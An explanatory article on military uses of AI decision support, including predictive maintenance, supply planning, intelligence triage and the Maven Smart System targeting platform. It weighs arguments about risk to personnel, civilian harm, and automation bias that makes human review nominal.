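# AI in military logistics and decision support: efficiency, risk to personnel and deference to automated recommendations

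## What these systems do and where the human decides

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for many tasks that do not involve autonomous weapons. Software forecasts which engines will fail, works out which spare parts a squadron should pack, selects drone footage for people to review, and proposes plans to commanders. These programs are decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer an assessment or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. The person formally makes the decision, but how much control they have in practice depends largely on what the software shows them and how long they have to review it.

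### Four uses

Predictive maintenance uses sensor and repair data to replace parts before they are likely to fail. The older methods are to replace parts on a fixed schedule, which throws away good ones, or to wait until they break. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, put the Pentagon's spending on those two methods at $90 billion a year.

The US Air Force's main tool for predictive maintenance is PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page, one set of models analyzes a component's failure history, and another uses aircraft sensor data to detect signs that a component is degrading. When a part passes a set limit of wear, the sensor models trigger an alert so maintainers know to replace it, as Air Force Times' *It ain’t broke, but still fix it* explains. The U.S. Air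 Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* credits PANDA with more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts across 16 types of aircraft, though this figure does not show how many parts were replaced. DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026) reports that forecasting software is used on the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, but officials told its reporter that most of the service's AI maintenance efforts were still experiments or market research.

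Supply planning starts from the same forecasts. US Air Force flying units deploy with a package of spares meant to last 30 days without resupply. Packing too many parts costs money, and packing too few can leave a unit unready for its mission (*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance*, 2024). A model that predicts failures can generate the packing list. Larger tools help plan supply for a whole theatre or class of goods. US Indo-Pacific Command is building a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool for supply and risk, and the Army has given the software company Palantir a $48.1 million contract to modernise ammunition management (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). For route planning, software can rank the ways of moving a load of fuel by time, distance and exposure to attack, and a transport officer picks one.

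Intelligence triage is the sorting of large amounts of intelligence so that analysts look first at what seems to matter most. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that analysts once typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and that this was the problem the first military image-recognition models had to solve (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). A model scans the feeds and alerts an analyst when an object of interest appears. Video that triggers no alert may then go unwatched, though some video went unwatched before.

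The fourth use is recommending a course of action, which is a candidate plan for a commander to decide on. When the plan is a strike, an analyst selects a target on a screen, and an algorithm proposes which aircraft or other asset should attack it and ranks the alternatives. The best-documented system that does this is the Maven Smart System.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence, supporting targeting and, increasingly, other staff work. It grew out of Project Maven, which began as an attempt to get through the backlog of drone video. In Lawfare's account of the first demonstration, Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, had the idea, and a colleague paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever one specific object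 appeared. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, to approve the project in April 2017.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and has remained the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System, which people often confuse. Maven is the programme, which includes the image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that displays the models' output beside many other feeds. According to Stanley, the platform came about because good models achieved little while analysts had to switch between eight disconnected screens.

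Use of Maven has grown quickly. In May 2024 a new contract opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct US forces by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) counted about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. The official figures are imprecise (Stanley's testimony in May still gave "over 50 thousand"), and a user may be a targeting officer or someone who logs in once a month.

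Since 1 October 2026, Marine Corps units at every level have been able to give authorised personnel their own Maven Smart System accounts. In *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, Vincent (2026) reports that the platform combines object detections from drone video and satellite imagery with troop records, logistics data and the status of supply chains. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports the AI chief's estimate that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. Stanley said at the conference Harper covered that the department was very good at tactical uses but not yet good at connecting supply and procurement data. NATO's own version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and may run on the alliance's classified network, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves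 Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, until recently called the Chief Digital and AI Office, is responsible for the US system. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the department's spokespersons would not confirm who directs the programme.

### From sensor to order

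Suppose a drone films a vehicle parked beside a warehouse. CSIS used public demonstrations and company documents to reconstruct the steps from such footage to a strike. In its reconstruction, people have several chances to catch a mistake, each of which depends on their seeing something specific.

The process begins with collecting data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents, which feed the platform. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Even at this stage, an image may be six hours old or a location slightly off. To notice such problems, a person needs the time and source of each item and some indication of which areas no sensor covered.

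A computer-vision model then finds and labels the vehicle, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The model chooses the label by measuring how closely a patch of pixels resembles examples from its training, so it may mistake a water tanker for a missile launcher. A box on a still picture is not enough for an analyst to catch that error. The analyst needs the original footage, the minutes before and after, and ideally the model's confidence and its second-best label. A launcher the model has missed is harder to catch, because nothing prompts anyone to look.

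The user then selects the vehicle as a target, and the recommendation algorithm ranks assets that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An option can top the list because a fuel figure is out of date or because the formula omits something important, such as another unit's need for the same aircraft. Anyone checking the ranking needs to see the criteria, the inputs and the options the software dropped.

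The user sees all of this on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations. Stanley has said that before the platform existed, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but it gave people several chances to notice that two records disagreed. On a merged display, two sources may seem to confirm each other when one is a copy of the other, so a reviewer needs to be able to trace each symbol back to the sensor or report behind it.

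Analysts then remain responsible for validating the labels, and CSIS writes that the platform makes this quick and straightforward. That speed is useful only if analysts still check the labels against the footage, for example by finding the tanker's hose. The record may look the same when an analyst has only clicked to confirm. Reviewers also need enough time for the number of items in the queue, and the authority to send one back.

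The commander's approval comes last, under a US policy that people must exercise judgement over the use of force. Commanders seldom see the raw footage and have to rely on their staff to have seen it. A note of who checked the identification, what they checked it against and any dissent would help the commander decide. If the commander approves, the user orders the strike from the same interface and watches the result on the same feeds, where an error may become visible too late to prevent it.

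Review is nominal when a person formally gives approval but could not have caught an error with the time and information available. An officer who signs off forty targets from a list of coordinates and yellow boxes has reviewed them only nominally, however conscientious the officer is.

A maintenance alert involves fewer steps. A sensor takes a reading, the system estimates wear, and if the estimate crosses a threshold, the flight line gets a message. The mechanic who receives it can open the engine and look, unlike an analyst assessing a distant vehicle. Even that check has limits, since a part that will fail in twenty flying hours may look sound today.

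### Labels and scores, then sentences

Most of the tools described so far make statistical forecasts or recognize images. Engineers train each one on data from one domain to answer one kind of question with a number or a label. Since about 2023, suppliers have been adding large language models, which learn from broad collections of text and code and produce sentences. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of a planned capability, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action, and moved parts of a plan forward from the same window.

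CSIS reports that language models in the Maven Smart System work on documents that users upload and can look for patterns across thousands of image detections. A former Maven technology chief says they also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Anthropic supplied the underlying model, Claude, until a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. DefenseScoop later reported that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. NATO's version can run models from Mistral and Meta, among others. The model can therefore change while the interface stays the same, and what users have learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new one.

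The systems also differ in their typical errors. A forecasting or vision model gives a wrong score or label, such as predicting 400 hours of engine life when the truth is 40, or labeling a tanker a "launcher". Each mistake is confined to a single output, and testers can count such mistakes by comparing outputs with known answers. A language model typically errs by writing a fluent false statement. Its summary of thirty reports may say that a brigade crossed a river on Tuesday when none of the reports mentions it, and the false sentence will read as smoothly as the true ones. The only sure way to find the error is to go back to the reports, which the summary was supposed to save people from reading.

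The two kinds of error can also combine. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, a language-model agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. If a detection in such a system is mislabeled, the agent's recommendation will rest on the wrong label, even if it is well argued.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an intelligence officer might accept the software's identification of a column as enemy armour even though a reliable patrol at the scene has radioed that the vehicles are civilian.

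Automation bias leads to two sorts of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation from an automated system, as when a crew chief pulls a healthy engine because of a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher under camouflage netting that the system did not mark. Neither error proves bias by itself. Someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes make a mistake as a result, but following it may still have been sensible. Showing bias requires comparing how often people defer to the system with how often deference is warranted.

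Algorithm aversion is the reverse, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn’t the military using it more?* (2022) describes a possible military case in its account of the GAO's findings. The auditors reported little buy-in among rank-and-file maintainers, and the services were not regularly replacing parts based on forecasts. But the auditors also blamed poor oversight and a lack of concrete objectives, and a mechanic who distrusts a forecast because it was built on bad records is not showing algorithm aversion.

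Calibrated reliance means following a system when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. A maintenance officer might act on software's forecast for an old engine with decades of data, but order an inspection when the same software scores a new component with few recorded failures. This requires knowing where the system is weak, and people can lose that knowledge through deskilling, the loss of the ability to do or check a task after leaving it to a machine. Analysts who have let software count vehicles for five years may no longer notice when the count is wrong.

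The ethical question is whether the lives, time and attention these systems save justify the risk that people will approve the machine's recommendations without judging them. One position is that armed forces should adopt the systems widely, because slow and tired human work also leads to deaths. Another is that armed forces should resist deference, because it reduces human judgement to a formality. A third is that armed forces can manage reliance if they design, test and train the person and the machine together.

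## The case for adoption: fewer people in danger and faster decisions

Supporters of wide adoption usually begin with commanders' duty to the people they command. After watching a demonstration of an electromagnetic gun with a range of over 200 miles, the US admiral Gary Roughead said he never wanted to see a sailor or a Marine "in a fair fight". General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, predicted in 1969 that Americans would applaud inventions that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes both men as examples of the dominant military view that there is nothing wrong with fighting without risk to one's own side.

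### The duty to avoid needless risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, argued formally for this view in *Moral Predators* (2010), a paper on drones. He starts from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. In the passage that Olsthoorn quotes, anyone who orders another person to accomplish a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means also must not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

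For drones, the argument has four steps:

1. A commander may not expose people to lethal danger that contributes nothing to a justified mission.
2. A drone can do work that would otherwise put a pilot in danger.
3. It can do so without a significant loss of capability, and without hindering the crew from acting justly.
4. The commander therefore has a duty to use the drone.

Strawser concludes that "we are obligated to employ UAV weapon systems" (uncrewed aerial vehicles). On his view, a commander wrongs a pilot by sending them on a mission that a drone could do equally well, even if the pilot returns safely. According to *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), Strawser justifies guns, tanks and planes on the same ground, provided that the war is just.

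The principle applies to supply convoys as well as aircraft. Suppose a brigade sends a fuel convoy down an exposed road every second day because its planners cannot tell how much fuel the forward units have left. If software could show them that every third day is enough, the extra runs would needlessly expose drivers to mines and ambushes. Planners who could drop those runs without a comparable sacrifice would owe it to the drivers to do so. Convoys arguably fit the principle better than drones do, since the dangerous trip does not take place at all.

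Much of the danger from equipment failure falls on people other than the mechanics. An engine that fails in flight endangers the aircrew, and a truck that breaks down on a contested road endangers whoever goes out to tow it. Mechanics are also at risk while they make repairs at a base within range of enemy missiles. A good forecast of failures would let them replace parts earlier and farther from the enemy.

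Strawser's principle is hardest to apply to analysts. It covers potentially lethal risk, and most analysts work far from the fighting, so it gives no direct reason to spare them sixteen hours of drone video. The argument must add that an analyst's attention protects other people, such as troops on patrol. Commanders would then owe it to those troops to provide the software. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) describes a training exercise in which a "cyber recon team" analysed social media, identified a planned ambush and directed a combat team away from it. An analyst who spends the morning watching footage of an empty road cannot give that kind of warning.

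### What counts as a comparable cost

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The test is fairly concrete for a drone, which must be able to fly the mission and let its crew see and hit the target as well as a pilot on the spot could. With decision support, the harm may come from a wrong recommendation that nobody catches, and it may fall on people other than those the software protected. If the fuel forecast is wrong, the drivers are safer, but a tank company runs out of fuel in front of the enemy.

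Similarly, critics of remote warfare have long argued that Western forces reduce their own casualties in ways that put local civilians in more danger. The sociologist Martin Shaw calls this risk transfer. Olsthoorn gives the example of the 1999 Kosovo war, in which about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. The ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. The just war theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves when this would save civilian lives.

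Olsthoorn replies that the risks to soldiers and civilians can fall together. A drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft, which should give its operators a better view of who is below. Refusing to use it might then increase the danger to both groups, just to prove the soldiers' valour. The same argument applies to decision-support software that reduces errors as well as exposure. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) propose judging autonomous weapons by whether they redistribute risk fairly, a test that would also suit decision-support systems.

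McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, argues that remote weapons appeal to democratic leaders who want to fight wars their citizens do not want to die for. Similarly, if software made each supply run or patrol safer, leaders might order more of them, and the total danger might not fall.

Strawser set a limit on drones that could attack without a pilot, saying in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones* that "you need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible". Anyone who applies his argument to decision support therefore has to show that the human reviewer still exercises judgement and that the review is not just nominal. His argument also makes adopting a particular tool a duty only after someone has shown that it works about as well as what it replaces, once its mistakes are counted.

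### Time to look for civilians

Another argument for adoption concerns harm to civilians. The law of war forbids armed forces to attack civilians and requires them to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from harm. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, argue that debates about military AI have neglected the second duty. They work at CNA, a US research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians.

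In Afghanistan, US forces had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target. CNA found that in about half the cases, troops had mistaken the civilians for the target. A more precise weapon does not prevent that mistake, but checking again before firing may. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two people were children. The military calls this tactical patience, which means taking the time to verify a target when the situation allows.

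There is some evidence that such care saves lives. After CNA's analysis in 2009, commanders in Afghanistan tightened the rules on air strikes and changed checkpoint procedures, among other measures. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. Commanders introduced the measures together, so the fall cannot be attributed to patience alone, and none of the measures needed AI.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four alerts that software could give operators. It could warn them when someone walks into the target area, or when the scene has changed since planners estimated the likely civilian harm, for example because more cars are parked outside a building. It could also warn them when they are no longer tracking the vehicle they started with, or when a roof bears a red cross or red crescent.

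They test the idea against the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The operators believed the driver of a car was a suicide bomber, but he was an aid worker, and a family was in the courtyard where the missile hit. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that an alert about people entering the area might have made the operators pause, and that a record of civilian sites might have shown that one of the car's earlier stops was at a humanitarian organisation. But this is a reconstruction after the fact. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video, and an algorithm would have had the same video. Operators who come to depend on such alerts may also take the absence of an alert to mean that nobody is there, which is an omission error.

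Marguiles also cites legal scholars who believe that the duty of "constant care" towards civilians includes trying to use AI to inform the people who plan attacks. If they are right, a force that had a reliable tool for this would have to justify not using it.

Lewis and Ilachinski want alerts that would interrupt a strike, whereas the systems that armed forces have bought mostly help staff complete one. In 2022 they saw no militaries seeking technology to reduce civilian harm. Their work supports faster intelligence triage only if analysts use the time saved to take a second look.

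### The cost of waiting

Officials add that people also die because of delays, though these deaths are less visible than those caused by software errors. If one army needs three days to plan an attack and its enemy needs one, the slower army will keep striking places the enemy has left, while its own troops remain exposed. By this reasoning, commanders who wait for a better-tested system should count the soldiers they lose in the meantime.

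Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, built the Pentagon's current AI strategy around this idea. In his memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how far a system's behaviour matches what people intend. One of the seven projects he ordered, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.

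Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. The Navy followed in July with its own strategy, which the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) presents as a way to speed up decisions and keep superiority at sea. Advocates of faster adoption usually name China or Russia as the rival. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports commanders' assurances that people will keep the final decision on strikes, and adds that those two countries have no qualms about replacing humans.

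The argument is convincing when the enemy sets the deadline, as in missile defence or an artillery duel. It is much weaker for engine repairs or a strike on a building that can wait a day. Hegseth doesn't estimate either risk, so his ranking of them is a policy judgement. An enemy that adopts AI first also gains little if the system misleads its commanders.

The office in charge must report each month on how fast the projects deploy and how much they shorten operations. Whether a system keeps its funding will depend largely on figures for its use and "mission impact". Benchmarks for model objectivity are planned, but the public text contains no measure of how often users catch a wrong recommendation.

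### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure in favour of adoption compares the staffing of two targeting cells, the teams that choose targets and assign weapons to them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, had more than 2,000.

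Probasco's team interviewed people who had built or used the system and watched one exercise in June 2023. The corps had developed the system through a series of such exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The comparison measures how many people a cell needs for a given output. It includes no error rate for either cell, and exercises are a poor guide to how often a team would mistake a family car for a military vehicle. The figure of 20 covers only the cell and leaves out staff at the companies, at least 21 of them, that worked on the software.

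Still, the saving matters to the moral argument because a smaller staff means fewer people in danger when a headquarters is within range of enemy missiles. Probasco describes the older process as manual, inefficient and open to error at every stage, so much of the work the corps no longer needs may have been copying data by hand. The comparison cannot show how many mistakes people caught while doing it.

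The best-known claim about time comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who oversaw the war with Iran. In a video released on 11 March 2026 and reported by DefenseScoop, he said advanced AI tools can cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. He also promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the processes or say how often the tools were right. Even if software sorts data in seconds, a person may still need time to judge the result. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

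### Ammunition and air planning

Supporters expect similar gains outside targeting. Maven's users have already applied it to logistics and disaster relief, according to the Army War College's podcast War Room. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) examine two further uses in detail in *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET brief from July.

One proposed use of AI is keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition. Each unit reports what it has fired, what it has left and what it expects to need over the next 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and officers fill the gaps by phone, email and chat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose connecting the stock figures to the list of planned targets in the Maven Smart System. The software could then keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review, and produce a delivery plan in minutes.

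The other use is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process by which planners turn a commander's guidance into a day of flights. Matching aircraft, crews, weapons and refuelling tankers to hundreds of targets now takes roughly 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think scheduling software like that used by parcel companies might reduce this to a few hours, including human review. They do not expect software to reliably choose weapons or plan each mission's tactics.

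Some of the benefit would come from better records. Planners often keep target lists in separate spreadsheets, which stop matching over time. If planners move a building to the no-strike list while one office is still using yesterday's copy, a crew may bomb a place that their own side has decided to spare. A single shared list would prevent that mistake without requiring anyone to decide faster. Of all the benefits in the brief, this one comes closest to meeting Strawser's condition of no comparable cost.

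No one has measured these benefits, because the proposed systems do not exist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco infer the benefits from Maven and from firms such as FedEx. A parcel company knows where its vans are and who can drive them, but the Air Force has no single record of which pilots are qualified to fire which missile. The two researchers consider access to such data a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

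### Where the saved time goes

The main objection to the case for adoption is that the time saved protects people only if planners spend it on checking. In their ammunition example, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that planners could use the time to respond faster or to review plans for longer and explore alternatives.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that choice. Ten analysts working eight hours have 4,800 minutes in total. If each possible target takes 40 minutes to find and sort and 20 minutes to check, they can process 80 a day. Suppose software cuts finding and sorting to 5 minutes. If the commander still wants 80 targets, the analysts have 55 minutes to check each one. If the commander keeps the 20-minute check and asks for as many targets as possible, they can process 192. If 5 per cent of targets wrongly pass the check, mistakes rise from 4 a day to nearly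 10, although each check is as careful as before. If the commander demands 480 targets, the analysts have only 5 minutes for each check.

The Army has higher ambitions. Probasco reports that its leaders hope firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

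So far, commanders seem to have used much of the saved time to do more. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day of the Iran war as would once have been possible. The ammunition proposal is based on the concern that artillery units using Maven will run out of shells. More shells mean more deliveries, so faster targeting could put more drivers on dangerous roads even if each delivery plan is better. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders may cut the time and staff for difficult judgements, and that officers may stop verifying information because they assume the software has already done it.

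Supporters can answer that faster decisions sometimes protect people directly. When a launcher is about to fire on a barracks, ten more minutes of checking may lead to more deaths than it prevents. Some also argue that a one-sided war ends sooner and does less harm overall. The first argument is sound, but it applies only to urgent strikes. The second is harder to test, and it cannot justify a particular strike on the wrong house. When a strike can be delayed, checking has little downside, and a commander who skips it to raise the daily total will struggle to meet Strawser's requirement that the chosen means not make the world worse.

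Commanders could address much of the objection by setting a minimum review time before they set the pace of operations. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest an automatic pause when software detects a risk to civilians, which would have a similar effect. A minimum matters less in maintenance, because a squadron has a fixed number of engines and a quicker forecast gives its mechanics time to inspect them. Target lists have no fixed size and can grow as fast as staff can work through them.

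## The case that deference empties human judgement

Critics of military decision-support software argue that although a person still signs the order, the signature may no longer reflect that person's judgement, because they had no real chance to form one. International lawyers developed much of this case in their work on targeting, and philosophers and military instructors have added to it. These critics want armed forces to counter deference by giving people the time, information and practice they need to make decisions, and few of them want to ban the software.

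Critics argue that reviewers may be unable to find an error, that software may determine which options reviewers see, that officers may lose skills they no longer practise, and that the nearest person may take the blame for a failure they could not control. These arguments rest more on reasoning than on measurement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, notes that little behavioural research exists on automation bias in military settings.

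### Approval that could not have caught the error

The law of war requires attackers to take precautions, including verifying, as far as feasible, that a target is a military one. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, scholars of international law, argue in *The ‘Need’ for Speed* (2024) that decision-support systems can make human judgement impossible or meaningless even when every recommendation goes to a person.

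Critics who say deference empties human judgement blame speed, scale and complexity. A fast process leaves reviewers too little time to examine each target. A long list of targets also encourages action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. And reviewers may be unable to follow how the software turned thousands of records into one name or building. More time would not solve that last problem, because an officer who sees only a score can give no more than a nominal review, even with a full hour.

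In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, examines the thinking behind such arrangements. Armed forces tend to divide work according to what people and machines each do better. The machine is supposed to sort the data while the person contributes judgement, but the person can end up just watching the machine, and people find it hard to stay vigilant. Bode argues that adding a human at the end of the process gives only the "nominal appearance" of control.

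Commanders often create the shortage of time themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she points out that armed forces have long delegated tasks to machines without requiring a person to control each step. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. The Navy's manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop and monitor the launch closely.

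The comparison works for tasks that engineers can test many times under similar conditions, and in which failure is obvious at once. Some engine forecasts come fairly close. Identifying a command post in an unfamiliar city does not, and a strike on the wrong building may stay in the records as a success until somebody investigates. Leaving a decision to software is reasonable when the software has a good record on that kind of decision. Without such a record, having a person sign off on its recommendations without examining them adds no protection.

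Other replies question how good human review ever was. Heller (2023), defending autonomous weapons against similar criticism, argues that critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions. He says decades of psychological research show no such person exists. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm researcher who proposed alerts for strike operators, also says civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. But he told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that software which copies current practice can speed up such errors. Poor human review in the past is a reason to improve the check, and doesn't justify a faster process without an effective one.

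### Choices made before the commander looks

Even a commander with plenty of time may choose from a list that leaves out the best option. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, compares the effect to looking at the world through a straw. The software may present a few courses of action without showing how many others exist or how it ranked them.

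Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy supplies from crossing a bridge. The software offers three strikes, each with a different aircraft and time. The commander studies them all and picks the one at night, when fewer civilians will be on the road. The commander has made a real judgement, but without considering whether to block the road beyond the bridge, because the people who configured the system gave it only weapons to choose from.

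People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, a bias known as anchoring. If the software estimates that a strike will kill 12 civilians, officers may raise their estimate only slightly when new information points to 40.

Dorsey gives an example of how a number can shape judgement without AI. In 2011 the United States introduced limits on the civilian deaths that a commander could accept in a strike without asking a superior. The limits were meant to send hard cases up the chain of command. She argues that they also risked making any number below the limit look acceptable, and so weakened the separate duty to avoid civilian harm. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

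Her deeper concern is proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in commentary she cites, says the rule leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement" and that applying it should rest on common sense and good faith. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, so if software scores and compares them, whoever chose the weights has already made part of the commander's decision.

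Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn that political choices can become part of a system's design, where commanders cannot see them. They also worry about many headquarters using similar models. Officers with different training may notice different signs of an enemy's deception, but they may all miss it if they start from the same model's summary.

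The same narrowing can affect how leaders see a whole war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more strikes lead to victory, and Feldstein thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The campaign against Iran hit 13,000 targets in its first month. By July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

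This does not show that the software caused the confusion. Dorsey recounts that American officials in Vietnam tracked their progress with a data system that scored hamlets on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective and manipulated reports made the scores a poor guide to conditions on the ground. Leaders who get targets faster can make the same mistake on a larger scale.

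Staffs have always filtered what commanders see, and a colonel who briefs three plans may have rejected ten. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says there were always bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while knowing less about the sources.

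Software could frame decisions better than a colonel, since it can keep a complete list of the options it rejected. But a commander can ask a colonel why a plan was dropped, and may learn over several months that this colonel is cautious about fuel and careless about roads. A commander would find it harder to learn a model's tendencies that well, especially if the supplier replaces it. A flaw in a model may also affect every headquarters rather than just one. The framing argument is therefore strongest against widely shared systems that hide their criteria and rejected options.

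### Judgement as a practised skill

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a slower danger, which she calls moral deskilling. Following Aristotle, she argues that people acquire moral skill much as they acquire a craft, by practising, making mistakes and being corrected by people who are already good at it. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth in many situations, until they know how much to say, to whom and when. Soldiers learn restraint in the use of force the same way, so they lose that practice when a machine takes over their decisions.

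Vallor argues that people are fit to overrule a decision only if they have made many similar decisions themselves. Human supervisors may therefore be effective in the first years of a new system, while the job still goes to people who once did the work, but their successors, who will have only supervised, may not be.

She was writing mainly about autonomous weapons, but one of her examples is a decision-support system. Researchers at West Point had developed an algorithm that ranked members of a terrorist network by their value as targets, and it tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above senior commanders. She asks what moral skills officers would still exercise if they relied on such rankings.

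John Ringquist and David Thompson, instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to commanders and their staffs in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They focus on Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation when rules cannot settle it. Officers develop it by deliberating. Deferring is also a kind of practice, they argue, and shapes character as much as independent judgement does. A staff officer who accepts 200 plans from the software without much thought is forming a habit of doing so.

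On this view, judgement can decline even while the software makes decisions more accurate and less biased. But Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose using it, and say an officer who routinely ignores a helpful tool may lack prudence. They want the Army to teach planning both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes have to work without it.

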